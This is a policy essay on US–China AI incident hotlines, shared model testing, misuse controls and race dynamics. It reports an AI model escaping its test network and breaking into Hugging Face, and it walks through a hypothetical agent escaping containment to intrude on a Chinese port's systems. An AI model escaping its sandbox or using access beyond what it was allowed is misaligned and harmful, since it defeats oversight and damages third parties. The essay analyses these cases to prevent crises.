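The longest delay may come before anyone reports the incident to the desk. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident threatened lives. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. Beijing could therefore know about a break-in days before Washington learned that an American company had caused it, and a misunderstanding is most likely during that time.

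### Proving that a message is real

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his cables through Western Union. He later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl, according to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law. According to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), one problem the crisis exposed was that the US and Soviet governments could not communicate quickly. They set up the first hotline in 1963.

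The original hotline between Washington and Moscow was a pair of teleprinters, not a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language so that the other side's translators could translate the messages carefully. Each government also gave the other paper tapes of random characters for encrypting the messages, so neither had to reveal its own secret codes.

A voice call would be quicker to set up, but software can now imitate almost anyone's voice. Digitally signed email would be cheap but could fail if an AI agent attacked the networks that carry it. *Call me maybe*, a study for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, warns that existing hotlines may not survive the conflicts they are meant to control, including cyber operations. The safest choice is therefore a dedicated text link with a satellite backup, and encryption keys that officials exchange in person.

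The operators of the 1963 line tested it every hour. A daily test would be enough for AI alerts and would also show whether someone was staffing the channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, say that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking", and a routine daily message is an easy way to start one.

### What the message contains

The desks could write freely or fill in a form. Free text suits unusual events, but tired officials forget things, and a loose phrase may sound like a threat in translation. The nuclear centres use short, fixed formats. According to Al-Sayed, agreeing on a form also makes governments think through technical and organisational questions they might otherwise put off.

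A first alert should cover what happened and when, who operates the AI system, whether it is still running, and how the other side can recognise and block it. It should also state what the sender does not know. It can leave out how the developer trained the model and who was to blame.

The US–Soviet hotline proved useful during the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the ship's aid. The Soviets could see the planes and, without the message, might have thought they were joining the war.

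### What the receiver owes, and what stays secret

The channel needs a rule requiring the receiver to at least acknowledge an alert, as past US–China contacts show. Logogram reports that American calls went unanswered in 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided. Kurt Campbell, who ran Asia policy in Biden's White House, complained in 2021 that a hotline to Beijing had rung for hours in an empty room.

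A junior Chinese officer may not dare to answer an alert before the leadership has decided what to say. Both governments could therefore authorise their duty officers in advance to confirm receipt within 15 minutes, with the understanding that this doesn't commit Beijing to anything.

Beyond that, the receiver could promise to pass the warning to the victim and to reply to questions by a set time. Neither military would promise not to retaliate for a day or two, as some would want, because a real attacker could use the pause. A promise to consider the alert before blaming the other government is weaker but realistic.

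Publishing every alert would inform other possible victims, but governments would then send fewer alerts. If every alert stayed secret, operators would not learn of weaknesses they need to repair. The two sides could let each other warn affected companies while keeping the messages themselves confidential. The channel's existence and test record need not be secret, and the presidents could announce the first successful test in Miami.

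### The line between the militaries

The September agreement also included work on a separate military channel. The two armed forces promised an early memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them, according to Xinhua. Xi had called for regular military dialogue to prevent crises, Geo News reports in *Xi calls for regular military dialogue with US to prevent crisis* (2026).

The military line should handle the most dangerous AI incidents, those that involve weapons or command networks, such as a drone that crosses a border after its software fails. Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests Washington might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, which could include cyberattacks. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* also lists a hotline for incidents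 involving autonomous AI among experts' proposals.

A new memorandum will achieve little if it leaves the 48-hour rule in place. It should let either side call without notice and require the civilian and military desks to copy each other on any alert that concerns both.

A good reason to keep the two desks apart, however, is that Beijing tends to cut military contacts when it is angry. The defence line was dormant in 2022 and 2023, according to Logogram. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Civilian talks are not completely safe either. China suspended climate talks in 2022 over a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives.

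A channel for warnings and notices can survive a dispute between governments. When Russia suspended its last remaining nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under an older agreement. The AI text could commit both governments to keep the desks open when they suspend other contacts.

Regular meetings would help too. Koh's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a report for IAPS, draws on the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers from both countries meet to discuss safety at sea. The people running the AI desks could meet in the same way to review past alerts and correct the form.

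### A break-in, hour by hour

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. According to press reports quoted in Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, Hugging Face found the intrusion but did not know who was responsible until OpenAI disclosed that its runaway model had done it.

Suppose something similar happens across the Pacific. An American company is testing an agent on a Friday evening in California, which is Saturday afternoon in China. The victim operates the port of Ningbo, a city with a large naval base.

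| Hour | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent finds a way out of its closed test network. Nobody notices. | The agent enters the port's scheduling system with a stolen password. |
| 2 | The test seems to be going normally. | Security staff spot an intruder that works faster than a person could, and tell the internet regulator. |
| 4 | An engineer sees the outgoing traffic and stops the agent. | Investigators trace the intruder to rented American servers. The port halts its cranes as a precaution. |
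| 5 | The company's lawyers want to know more before they tell anyone. | Naval officers ask whether Washington is preparing for a fight over Taiwan. |
| 6 | The company phones the American desk. | A military cyber unit proposes to break into the American servers. |
| 7 | The desk sends its first message. | The Chinese desk acknowledges it and informs the regulator and the defence ministry. |
| 12 | The desk answers Chinese questions. | The port finds the addresses from the message in its own logs. |
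| 24 | The desk sends a fuller report. | The port is working again. |

Hours 4 to 7 are the most dangerous. The intruder's speed suggests a well-funded attacker, the servers are American, and the target is close to a fleet. Even the engineer's quick reaction makes things look worse, because an intruder that suddenly goes quiet may have planted something and left.

American officials could make the same mistake in reverse. According to Nonzero, Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research group EleutherAI, said of the July break-in that "it would be considered an act of cyberwarfare" if the model had been Chinese. If the Chinese unit breaks into the American servers at hour 6, Washington will see a deliberate attack, and Beijing will take the message at hour 7 for an excuse.

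A good first message would read something like this:

> This is a provisional first report, sent Saturday at 12:00 UTC. An AI agent under test at an American company entered computers at the port of Ningbo between about 05:00 and 09:00 UTC today. The United States government did not order or approve this. The company stopped the agent at 09:00. We do not know whether it copied or changed data, or left software behind. The network addresses and account name the agent used are below. We have found no sign of it in other Chinese systems and are still checking. An engineer is available on this line now. We will report again by 18:00 UTC.

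The denial alone would not persuade anyone, because a guilty government would say the same. The times, addresses and account name are more useful, since the port can compare them with its own records. The desk should check with the American intelligence agencies before sending the denial. If they cannot answer within the hour, it should leave out the denial and send the rest.

The technical details would also save the victim time. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, safeguards on the American models it tried first blocked it from submitting the attacker's commands for analysis. It turned instead to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). An American victim of a Chinese agent might have the same problem.

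### Whether governments would report their own failures

Governments dislike admitting mistakes, and the United States and China both have reputations to protect. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public for two days, until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Secrecy failed because other countries could measure the radiation. Within five months, governments adopted a convention on early notice of nuclear accidents, which both the United States and China joined.

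A break-in is similar in that the victim often finds out anyway. The government responsible then has to choose between admitting an accident and being suspected of an attack, and admitting the accident is much less dangerous. This reason for reporting is strongest in the cases that matter most for preventing a war.

A government has little incentive to report an incident that the victim hasn't noticed. It may hope that the problem stays hidden, and no wording will change that. The channel would miss some incidents, perhaps many, but those are less likely to set off a crisis while they stay hidden.

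American officials may object that they would send most of the alerts, because American companies run more of the most capable agents, and that this could make the United States look careless. But for the same reason, American accidents are the most likely to be mistaken for American attacks, so Washington has the most to gain from a channel that Beijing trusts.

### What an alert gives away, and how it could deceive

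Sending an alert gives a rival some information. If Washington reports that an agent escaped a test network and broke into a port's computer systems, Beijing learns that the agent could do this. But the port's own logs already show much of how the break-in worked, and the alert form leaves out the model's design.

The hard case is an agent that uses a software flaw nobody else knows about. Intelligence agencies might want to keep such a flaw for their own operations, while the victim needs to close it. The sender could advise the port to disconnect a particular product without explaining why. Even that would hint at the flaw, so the two governments should decide before an incident how much they will say.

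A government could also attack on purpose and then blame a runaway agent. The channel would make this lie slightly easier to tell, but it would not oblige anyone to believe it. The receiver can keep defending its networks and ask for logs, and a government that repeatedly reports the same kind of accident will lose credibility. But an attacker who is starting a war may need the lie to work only once, so neither military should relax its defenses because of a message alone.

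False alerts could do harm in smaller ways, such as by persuading the other side to shut down a working system. The receiver should check a warning against its own records before taking anything important offline, and it should not open attached programs. It can acknowledge a message without revealing how much it had already detected.

This section reasonably assumes that the two governments distrust each other. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. An alert channel is a good place to try such cooperation, because the receiver can check much of what it hears and gives up very little by listening.

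## Sharing tests and acting against misuse by third parties

Governments can also act before an incident by testing models for dangerous abilities and keeping those abilities away from criminals and terrorists. The United States and China can discuss this more easily than their rivalry because both are targets, and stopping such groups would not put either country at a disadvantage.

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy calls misuse by non-state groups "the clearest opportunity for early cooperation". A small poll partly supports this view. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate 12 topics for their value and for the chance that official talks would make progress. Non-state groups, biosecurity controls on models, and AI help with weapons of mass destruction all scored near the top on the two ratings combined. But the seven former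 US officials in the poll gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair open-source software a better than even chance of progress. People who have negotiated with Beijing seem to doubt that a shared interest is enough for talks to succeed.

One difficulty is deciding who counts as a terrorist. In September 2026 the UN Security Council prepared its first statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over which groups to mention and how to describe new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Washington and Beijing also disagree about some groups, so a leaders' text should describe forbidden acts without naming anyone.

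### Mythos and the May agenda

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not publicly release Mythos, a model that excels at finding software flaws, but would let selected organisations use it to repair their own systems through Project Glasswing. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Semafor, citing The New York Times, described this as a refusal to give Beijing access.

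MacCarthy and Schonander consider the Mythos announcement the turning point in reviving the AI talks. Chinese officials worried about being left exposed, and American officials had to expect that Chinese models would soon find such flaws too, as Singer predicted in May. The administration began considering government review of new models before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*.

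But the presidents did not define the problem in Beijing. When reporters asked Trump whether the guardrails he had discussed covered biological, nuclear or cyber risks, he answered "Could be, yeah", according to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026).

Washington then restricted access further. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive questions about biology and cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department told the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut down both models for everyone to make sure it complied (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). An unnamed source said the order was partly due to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese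 access* (2026). By mid-July Washington had lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

Triolo wants Chinese networks to be better defended, but he calls Chinese access to such models "politically radioactive" in Washington. An agreement on misuse therefore has to work without that access.

### Attacks on banks and infrastructure

Banks in both countries run much of the same open-source software, so one repair can protect them all. The presidents could agree that when AI models find serious flaws in widely used programs, each government will make sure the programs' maintainers are told. Neither government would have to report the flaws directly to the other. The governments could also exchange warnings about criminal groups, including the groups' methods and network addresses.

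Intelligence agencies are the main obstacle to sharing software flaws, because they use unrepaired ones for spying. The US government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to keep secret. Since 2021 China has required companies to report new flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and American analysts suspect that Chinese spies benefit from these reports. Both governments would probably break a promise to disclose every flaw. A promise limited to an agreed list of programs that banks, hospitals and power companies depend on would be easier to keep.

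A pledge to act against criminals should commit each government to something the other can observe, such as answering within three days when the other government tells it of an attack from its territory. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to give its companies a commercial advantage. Kimmel describes that pledge as short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

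### Help with biological weapons

On 23 September 2026, the day before the presidents met in Washington, Amodei asked the Security Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). A report from the World Internet Conference, which China's main AI regulator organises, also proposed joint restrictions on AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

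A ban on its own would change little, because both countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which already forbids biological weapons however they are made. Since 2004, a Security Council resolution has also required every state to outlaw their production by non-state groups, but terrorists ignore such laws.

The useful steps would be those each government asks its own companies to take. Developers can test whether a model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen, and block those answers. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Singer also suggests better physical security at biological laboratories, though that would have to happen worldwide.

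Trump has reason to like this item, since he promised in his 2025 speech to the UN General Assembly to lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of AI. The greatest risk is that the talks turn into an exchange of accusations. The State Department has questioned whether China complies with the convention, Beijing has demanded more openness about American-backed laboratories abroad, and the two governments still argue about the origins of Covid-19. A text about non-state groups would avoid most of these disputes. It could commit each side to work with its developers to prevent their models from helping anyone make biological weapons.

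### Testing models before release

China already makes companies register and test their models, although its early rules were mainly about controlling information online. In 2026, Trump signed an order setting up a framework for companies to work with the US government on model risks. The two systems are too different to merge, but each government could improve its own.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country tests models to protect its own people, whatever the other does, and talks help both do it better. American officials could not rely on a Chinese assurance alone that Beijing takes a risk seriously, but they could tell from a detailed conversation whether their counterparts had thought about it. Sheehan concedes that understanding a risk does not guarantee action. Well-briefed officials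 could also describe tests that companies skip.

McGuire wants the talks to produce agreements that constrain Chinese AI development in return for modest constraints on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander object that this would turn an exchange of good practice into an arms control negotiation. They are probably right about the Miami meeting, because Trump has rejected even domestic limits.

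The two governments first need to agree on what their terms mean. Triolo expected officials to begin with basic ones, such as what a frontier model is, according to Quartz (2026). Familiar words can also be misunderstood. Kimmel warns that when Xi asks for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats as well as protecting users.

### What testers can share

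Suppose American testers want to know whether a model could rob a bank. They build an isolated copy of a bank's network, let the model attack it 100 times and count how often it reaches the payment system.

| Information | In this example | Danger in sharing it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and methods | A model is dangerous if it reaches the payment system at least 10 times in 100 without human help | Low, though it gives a rival a target to aim for | Share, and publish where possible |
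| Results on one's own models | The newest model succeeded 14 times | Moderate, because it shows how far ahead a developer is and which model criminals should try | Share for released models, in broad terms, once safeguards work |
| Test questions and attack techniques | The copied network, its flaws and the prompts that got the model to attack | High, because an attacker could use them at once | Keep at home |

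*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) supports this order. It considers whether joint work would advance AI in general, help the rival in particular, expose secrets or allow sabotage. It rates shared protocols among the safest options because they mostly record what both sides already know. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also rates risk management protocols and incident reporting as safer subjects than technical work.

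Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance are especially sensitive to share. Testers once found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and developers then used this to improve their products. Sheehan would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. The principle is sensible, although nobody can measure those percentages that precisely in advance.

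Keeping these techniques secret is also risky, because a Chinese tester without them might pass a dangerous model that criminals later use against Americans. The two sides could reduce this risk by running their own secret tests on the same published model and comparing scores. If the Americans recorded 14 successful attacks and the Chinese only two, the Chinese would learn, without seeing the American test, that their own was too weak.

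This kind of selective sharing has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could explain the locks without revealing how the weapons worked. Most testing methods, though not attack techniques, can likewise be explained without revealing sensitive details.

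Test results are harder to trade fairly because Beijing would gain more from them. American testers can already download and examine most leading Chinese models, as the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did with DeepSeek's in 2025, but Chinese testers cannot do this with the strongest American models. Learning how Chinese regulators check that companies run the tests would be more useful to Washington than the results.

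### Which offices could exchange them

In both countries, the people who know most about testing models usually have little authority, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. CAISI has testers but cannot commit the US government. The Treasury can reach the banks and the presidents, but it does not specialise in testing frontier models.

China's apparent counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety & Development Association, a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own. CAISI would do better to work with Shanghai AI Lab, which runs its own tests, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus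 2026* lists researchers from both as participants, along with staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so some of the specialists may already know each other.

On cyberattacks, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could work with China's national computer emergency response team. Bessent and He Lifeng would approve the topics, and each delegation would need a security official to check what its testers planned to hand over.

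### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the largest gap in any agreement on misuse because users can remove their safeguards. The problem affects China more than the United States, since almost all of China's leading models are open.

Quartz reported in July that both governments were considering restrictions, for different reasons. Washington was exploring limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to China's most capable models. The American limits would not stop criminals from using Chinese models. The Chinese curbs might, but they would be hard to reconcile with Xi's claim to be the leading advocate of open-source AI.

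MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to use the talks to press China to close its models. Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its companies, and the Trump administration also promotes open models. Open models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when it used a Chinese one to investigate the July break-in. But each government could ask developers to run the most serious tests before they release an open model.

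### Copying by distillation

American officials also accuse Chinese labs of distillation, or training models on a rival model's answers. Bessent said on 21 July that the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models were built on American ones, according to Asia Times (2026). *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, instead attributed American alarm to the strength of Chinese models. The Chinese columnist Chen Xia predicted that the talks would produce only "toothless risk management clauses".

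The dispute makes sharing harder, because a company that thinks a rival is copying its models will not want to explain how it tests them. Copying is also partly a safety problem, since a copy may acquire the original's skills without its safeguards. But the dispute is mainly about property and belongs in the trade talks. Bessent and He run those talks too, so they will have to deliberately keep the two agendas separate. The AI talks can address the safety problem through testing before release, which would catch a dangerous model however its developer had trained it.

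### The Security Council session

Amodei made his proposal at a meeting convened by France, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He also wanted common testing standards and ways for states to verify each other's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for shared standards for measuring what models can do and secure channels for governments and infrastructure operators to report new weaknesses. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents.

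Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, suggested making companies share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. Defenders could learn a lot from them, but the trace of a successful break-in also shows attackers how to repeat it, so rival governments should exchange only edited versions.

The Council is unlikely to turn these ideas into binding rules. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls, while China asked for equal attention to development and security, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Any of the three could veto a resolution. Trump and Xi could still agree between themselves on a sentence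 about biological misuse.

Pakistan raised the main objection from the developing world, warning that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries, so its position also suits Beijing. But the concern is reasonable, because the American order in June covered every foreign national, including hospital staff and bank engineers in countries with no part in the rivalry. Roytburg adds that extensive testing is easiest for a few rich companies, including those proposing it.

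The objection is much weaker against a ban on help with biological weapons, because no legitimate user needs such help. The Biological Weapons Convention answered a similar complaint by promising members the fullest possible exchange of biological knowledge for peaceful purposes, although poorer countries say richer ones have not kept that promise. Washington and Beijing could offer something more concrete by publishing their testing methods and making software fixes available to everyone. Xi could present this as sharing AI with the developing world, and Bessent could use it to spread American practices abroad.

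## Why the race itself is hard to negotiate

Alerts, shared tests and rules against misuse would leave each country free to build stronger models as fast as it can. Agreeing to slow down is much harder, even when both governments think speed is dangerous. Each side feels pressure to develop AI faster and less carefully because it expects the other to do the same. Researchers call this pressure race dynamics, and a simple game helps explain it.

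### A game with two choices

Suppose each country can either pace its AI development, leaving time for safety work, or race. A country that races while the other paces gains a lead worth V, and the other country loses V. The probability of a shared disaster, such as an AI system that nobody can control, rises by p if one country races and by q if both do. Each country would lose D in such a disaster. The numbers below use V = 10 and D = 100.

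| Outcome for one country | Payoff | p = 0.05, q = 0.08 | p = 0.15, q = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races, the other paces | V − pD | 5 | −5 |
| It paces, the other races | −V − pD | −15 | −25 |
| Both race | −qD | −8 | −20 |

With the lower probabilities, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing gives it 5 instead of 0 if the other paces, and −8 instead of −15 if the other races. Both therefore race and get −8 each, although they would get 0 each if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise to pace gives little assurance here, because each country gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

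With the higher probabilities, a country that expects the other to pace should pace too, since racing alone would leave it 5 worse off. If it expects the other to race, it should still race, because −20 is better than −25. The countries can therefore settle into either pacing or racing together, depending on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, a country should pace if it thinks the other is more likely than not to pace. The two presidents could help here by promising to pace, since neither would have a reason to break a promise that both believed.

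Racing alone is worth V − pD, so it is attractive only while p is below V/D, which is 0.10 in this example. A greater danger or a smaller prize makes pacing easier to agree on. If a lead were worth 50 instead of 10, p would have to exceed 0.50 before either country preferred to pace alongside the other.

The two governments may also estimate p differently. Suppose Washington believes the lower pair of probabilities and Beijing the higher pair. Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing would prefer that both pace, but it expects Washington to race, so it races too. The outcome is the same if the beliefs are reversed. An agreement therefore needs both governments to think the danger is high enough.

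It is hard for either side to persuade the other that frontier AI is dangerous, because a rival's warning may be a trick to slow the other side down. Some Chinese officials at first thought the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model was hype. A worried government also has reason to hide its worry, since showing it would invite the other side to ask for more in return for an agreement. Evidence that each side can check for itself, such as by testing a published model, is more likely to change minds.

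### How the two governments describe the stakes

American officials talk as if V were very large. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk", above safety and job losses, Seth reports. If his September warning that "nothing else would matter" after a Chinese victory were literally true, hardly any probability of disaster would justify slowing down. In a clip played on a Brookings podcast, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Trump has resisted calls to slow development, arguing that China would catch up.

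In the same speech, according to Seth, Bessent again credited the American lead for China's willingness to talk and concluded that "we have to stay ahead". On this view, China would have no reason to keep an agreement that let it catch up. Beijing could conclude that Washington will only ever offer terms that leave China behind.

Chinese leaders have also called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance, while asking for control of the risks, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). At the White House in September, Xi said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good, The Business Times reports. But China also claims an equal right to develop AI and blames American export controls for holding back its companies. From Beijing's point of view, a limit agreed while China is behind would make permanent a disadvantage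 that Washington helped create. This objection is an inference from China's stated positions, but American negotiators should expect to hear it.

The two sides may fear different disasters. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that "hostile forces" could use AI to threaten the country's political and ideological security, for example by spreading rumours with fake video. He also named Claude and GPT as models that could help attackers exploit software weaknesses. Slower development in China would do little about either danger. In the game, each country's restraint protects both. That holds for the danger of a system escaping human control, but much less for political rumours.

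### How large the American lead is

Several groups' estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models range from a couple of weeks to more than a year. Much of the difference comes from how and when each group measured the gap.

One method measures the American lead in months. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds when an American model first reached the score of the best Chinese one. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. A November 2026 reply to a post by Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, applies the same method to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October. The model scored 162, which an American model had first exceeded on 23 April, so the gap was six months.

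CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and similarly estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one set of coding comparisons. American officials had until then taken comfort in a presumed lead of six to 12 months, according to the same article. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The headline of that piece put the gap at a couple of weeks.

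Later evidence was less dramatic. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). By mid-September it had fallen from third to ninth in one independent ranking, behind newer models from four American companies, ABC News reports. The gap will usually look small just after a Chinese release and large just after an American one.

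The gap also depends on the skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, covering 41 known software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, but the best American models did so about 20 times.

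Other estimates give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look small. According to Futurism, Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the top American model 2.7% ahead in March on Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%.

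Percentages like these are hard to interpret. If the top Arena score is about 1,500, a lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, and people would prefer the higher-scoring model in about 56 of 100 comparisons. These votes are a poor measure of the gap on the hardest tasks, because voters mostly ask questions that both models can answer well.

| Estimate | Date | Chinese models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average on its index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months |
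| Stanford, Arena votes | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% |
| China Daily | October 2026 | about 3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on Epoch's index | October 2026 | 6 months |

Chinese models appear to be roughly half a year behind in general ability and further behind in cyberattacks. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests the gap may widen to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

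The difference in ability that a lead of a few months represents also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, have trailed closed ones by an average of eight index points since January 2026, which Epoch AI converts to four months. But a separate Epoch AI analysis found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points would take nearly seven months. The frontier has probably moved faster in 2026, in which case each month of lead represents a larger difference in ability than before.

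The American advantage in computing power is much bigger than the advantage in models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine to one, whereas older data on AI clusters implied roughly five to one. Parrack thinks that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, but that its research might be only 1.9 times as fast, because doubling the number of experiments does not double the number of discoveries. Export controls account for part of the computing advantage, and money for much of the rest. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the House committee on China that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

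The most useful question for a negotiator may be how the gap between American and Chinese models would change if the United States slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. Slower American progress would leave less to copy, so China might slow down too. Nobody has a reliable measure of how much of Chinese capability depends on American models.

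### Terms for a leader and a follower

The two countries would want different agreements, although the game treats them as equals. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and both agree not to train anything stronger than today's best American model for a year. Chinese developers would reach that limit after seven months, and the two countries would be level when the year ended. If both instead worked at half their normal speed, China would need 14 months to reach today's American level, which would double the American lead as measured in time.

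Some Americans openly want a longer lead. Anthropic argues that stopping chip smuggling and distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead" and that this would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Whoever has a comfortable lead can take more care. But a Chinese official who reads that argument will find it harder to believe that American proposals to slow down are only about safety.

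Even an agreement that suited both countries today might not last. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) notes that fighting destroys resources, so both sides would nearly always prefer some settlement to war. They may still fight because they cannot bind themselves to keep the settlement. A weak state that will soon be strong can promise its rival generous terms, but it will want to revise them once it is strong. The rival foresees this and, in Powell's words, tries to "lock in a higher payoff while it still has the chance". Powell finds that the danger comes from shifts in power that are both large and rapid.

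AI could produce such shifts. Under a common ceiling, Washington would lose its lead and might expect a stronger China to demand better terms or leave the agreement, which would give it a reason to keep racing while it was ahead. Beijing worries that if the agreement limited training but let both countries keep adding chips, the United States could build an even larger stock and race ahead as soon as the agreement ended.

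Powell's argument also covers concessions that change later bargaining power. For example, China could use advanced chips gained in a deal to build stronger models and then negotiate from a better position. A short agreement with little effect on the balance of power would be easier to keep, since neither side would have much to lose before the next renewal, but it would leave less time for safety work.

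### What inspectors would see

Close inspection could reassure each side that the other was limiting its pace of AI development, but it could also expose secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that their side gains a military advantage. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides will not agree, even when a limit would benefit both.

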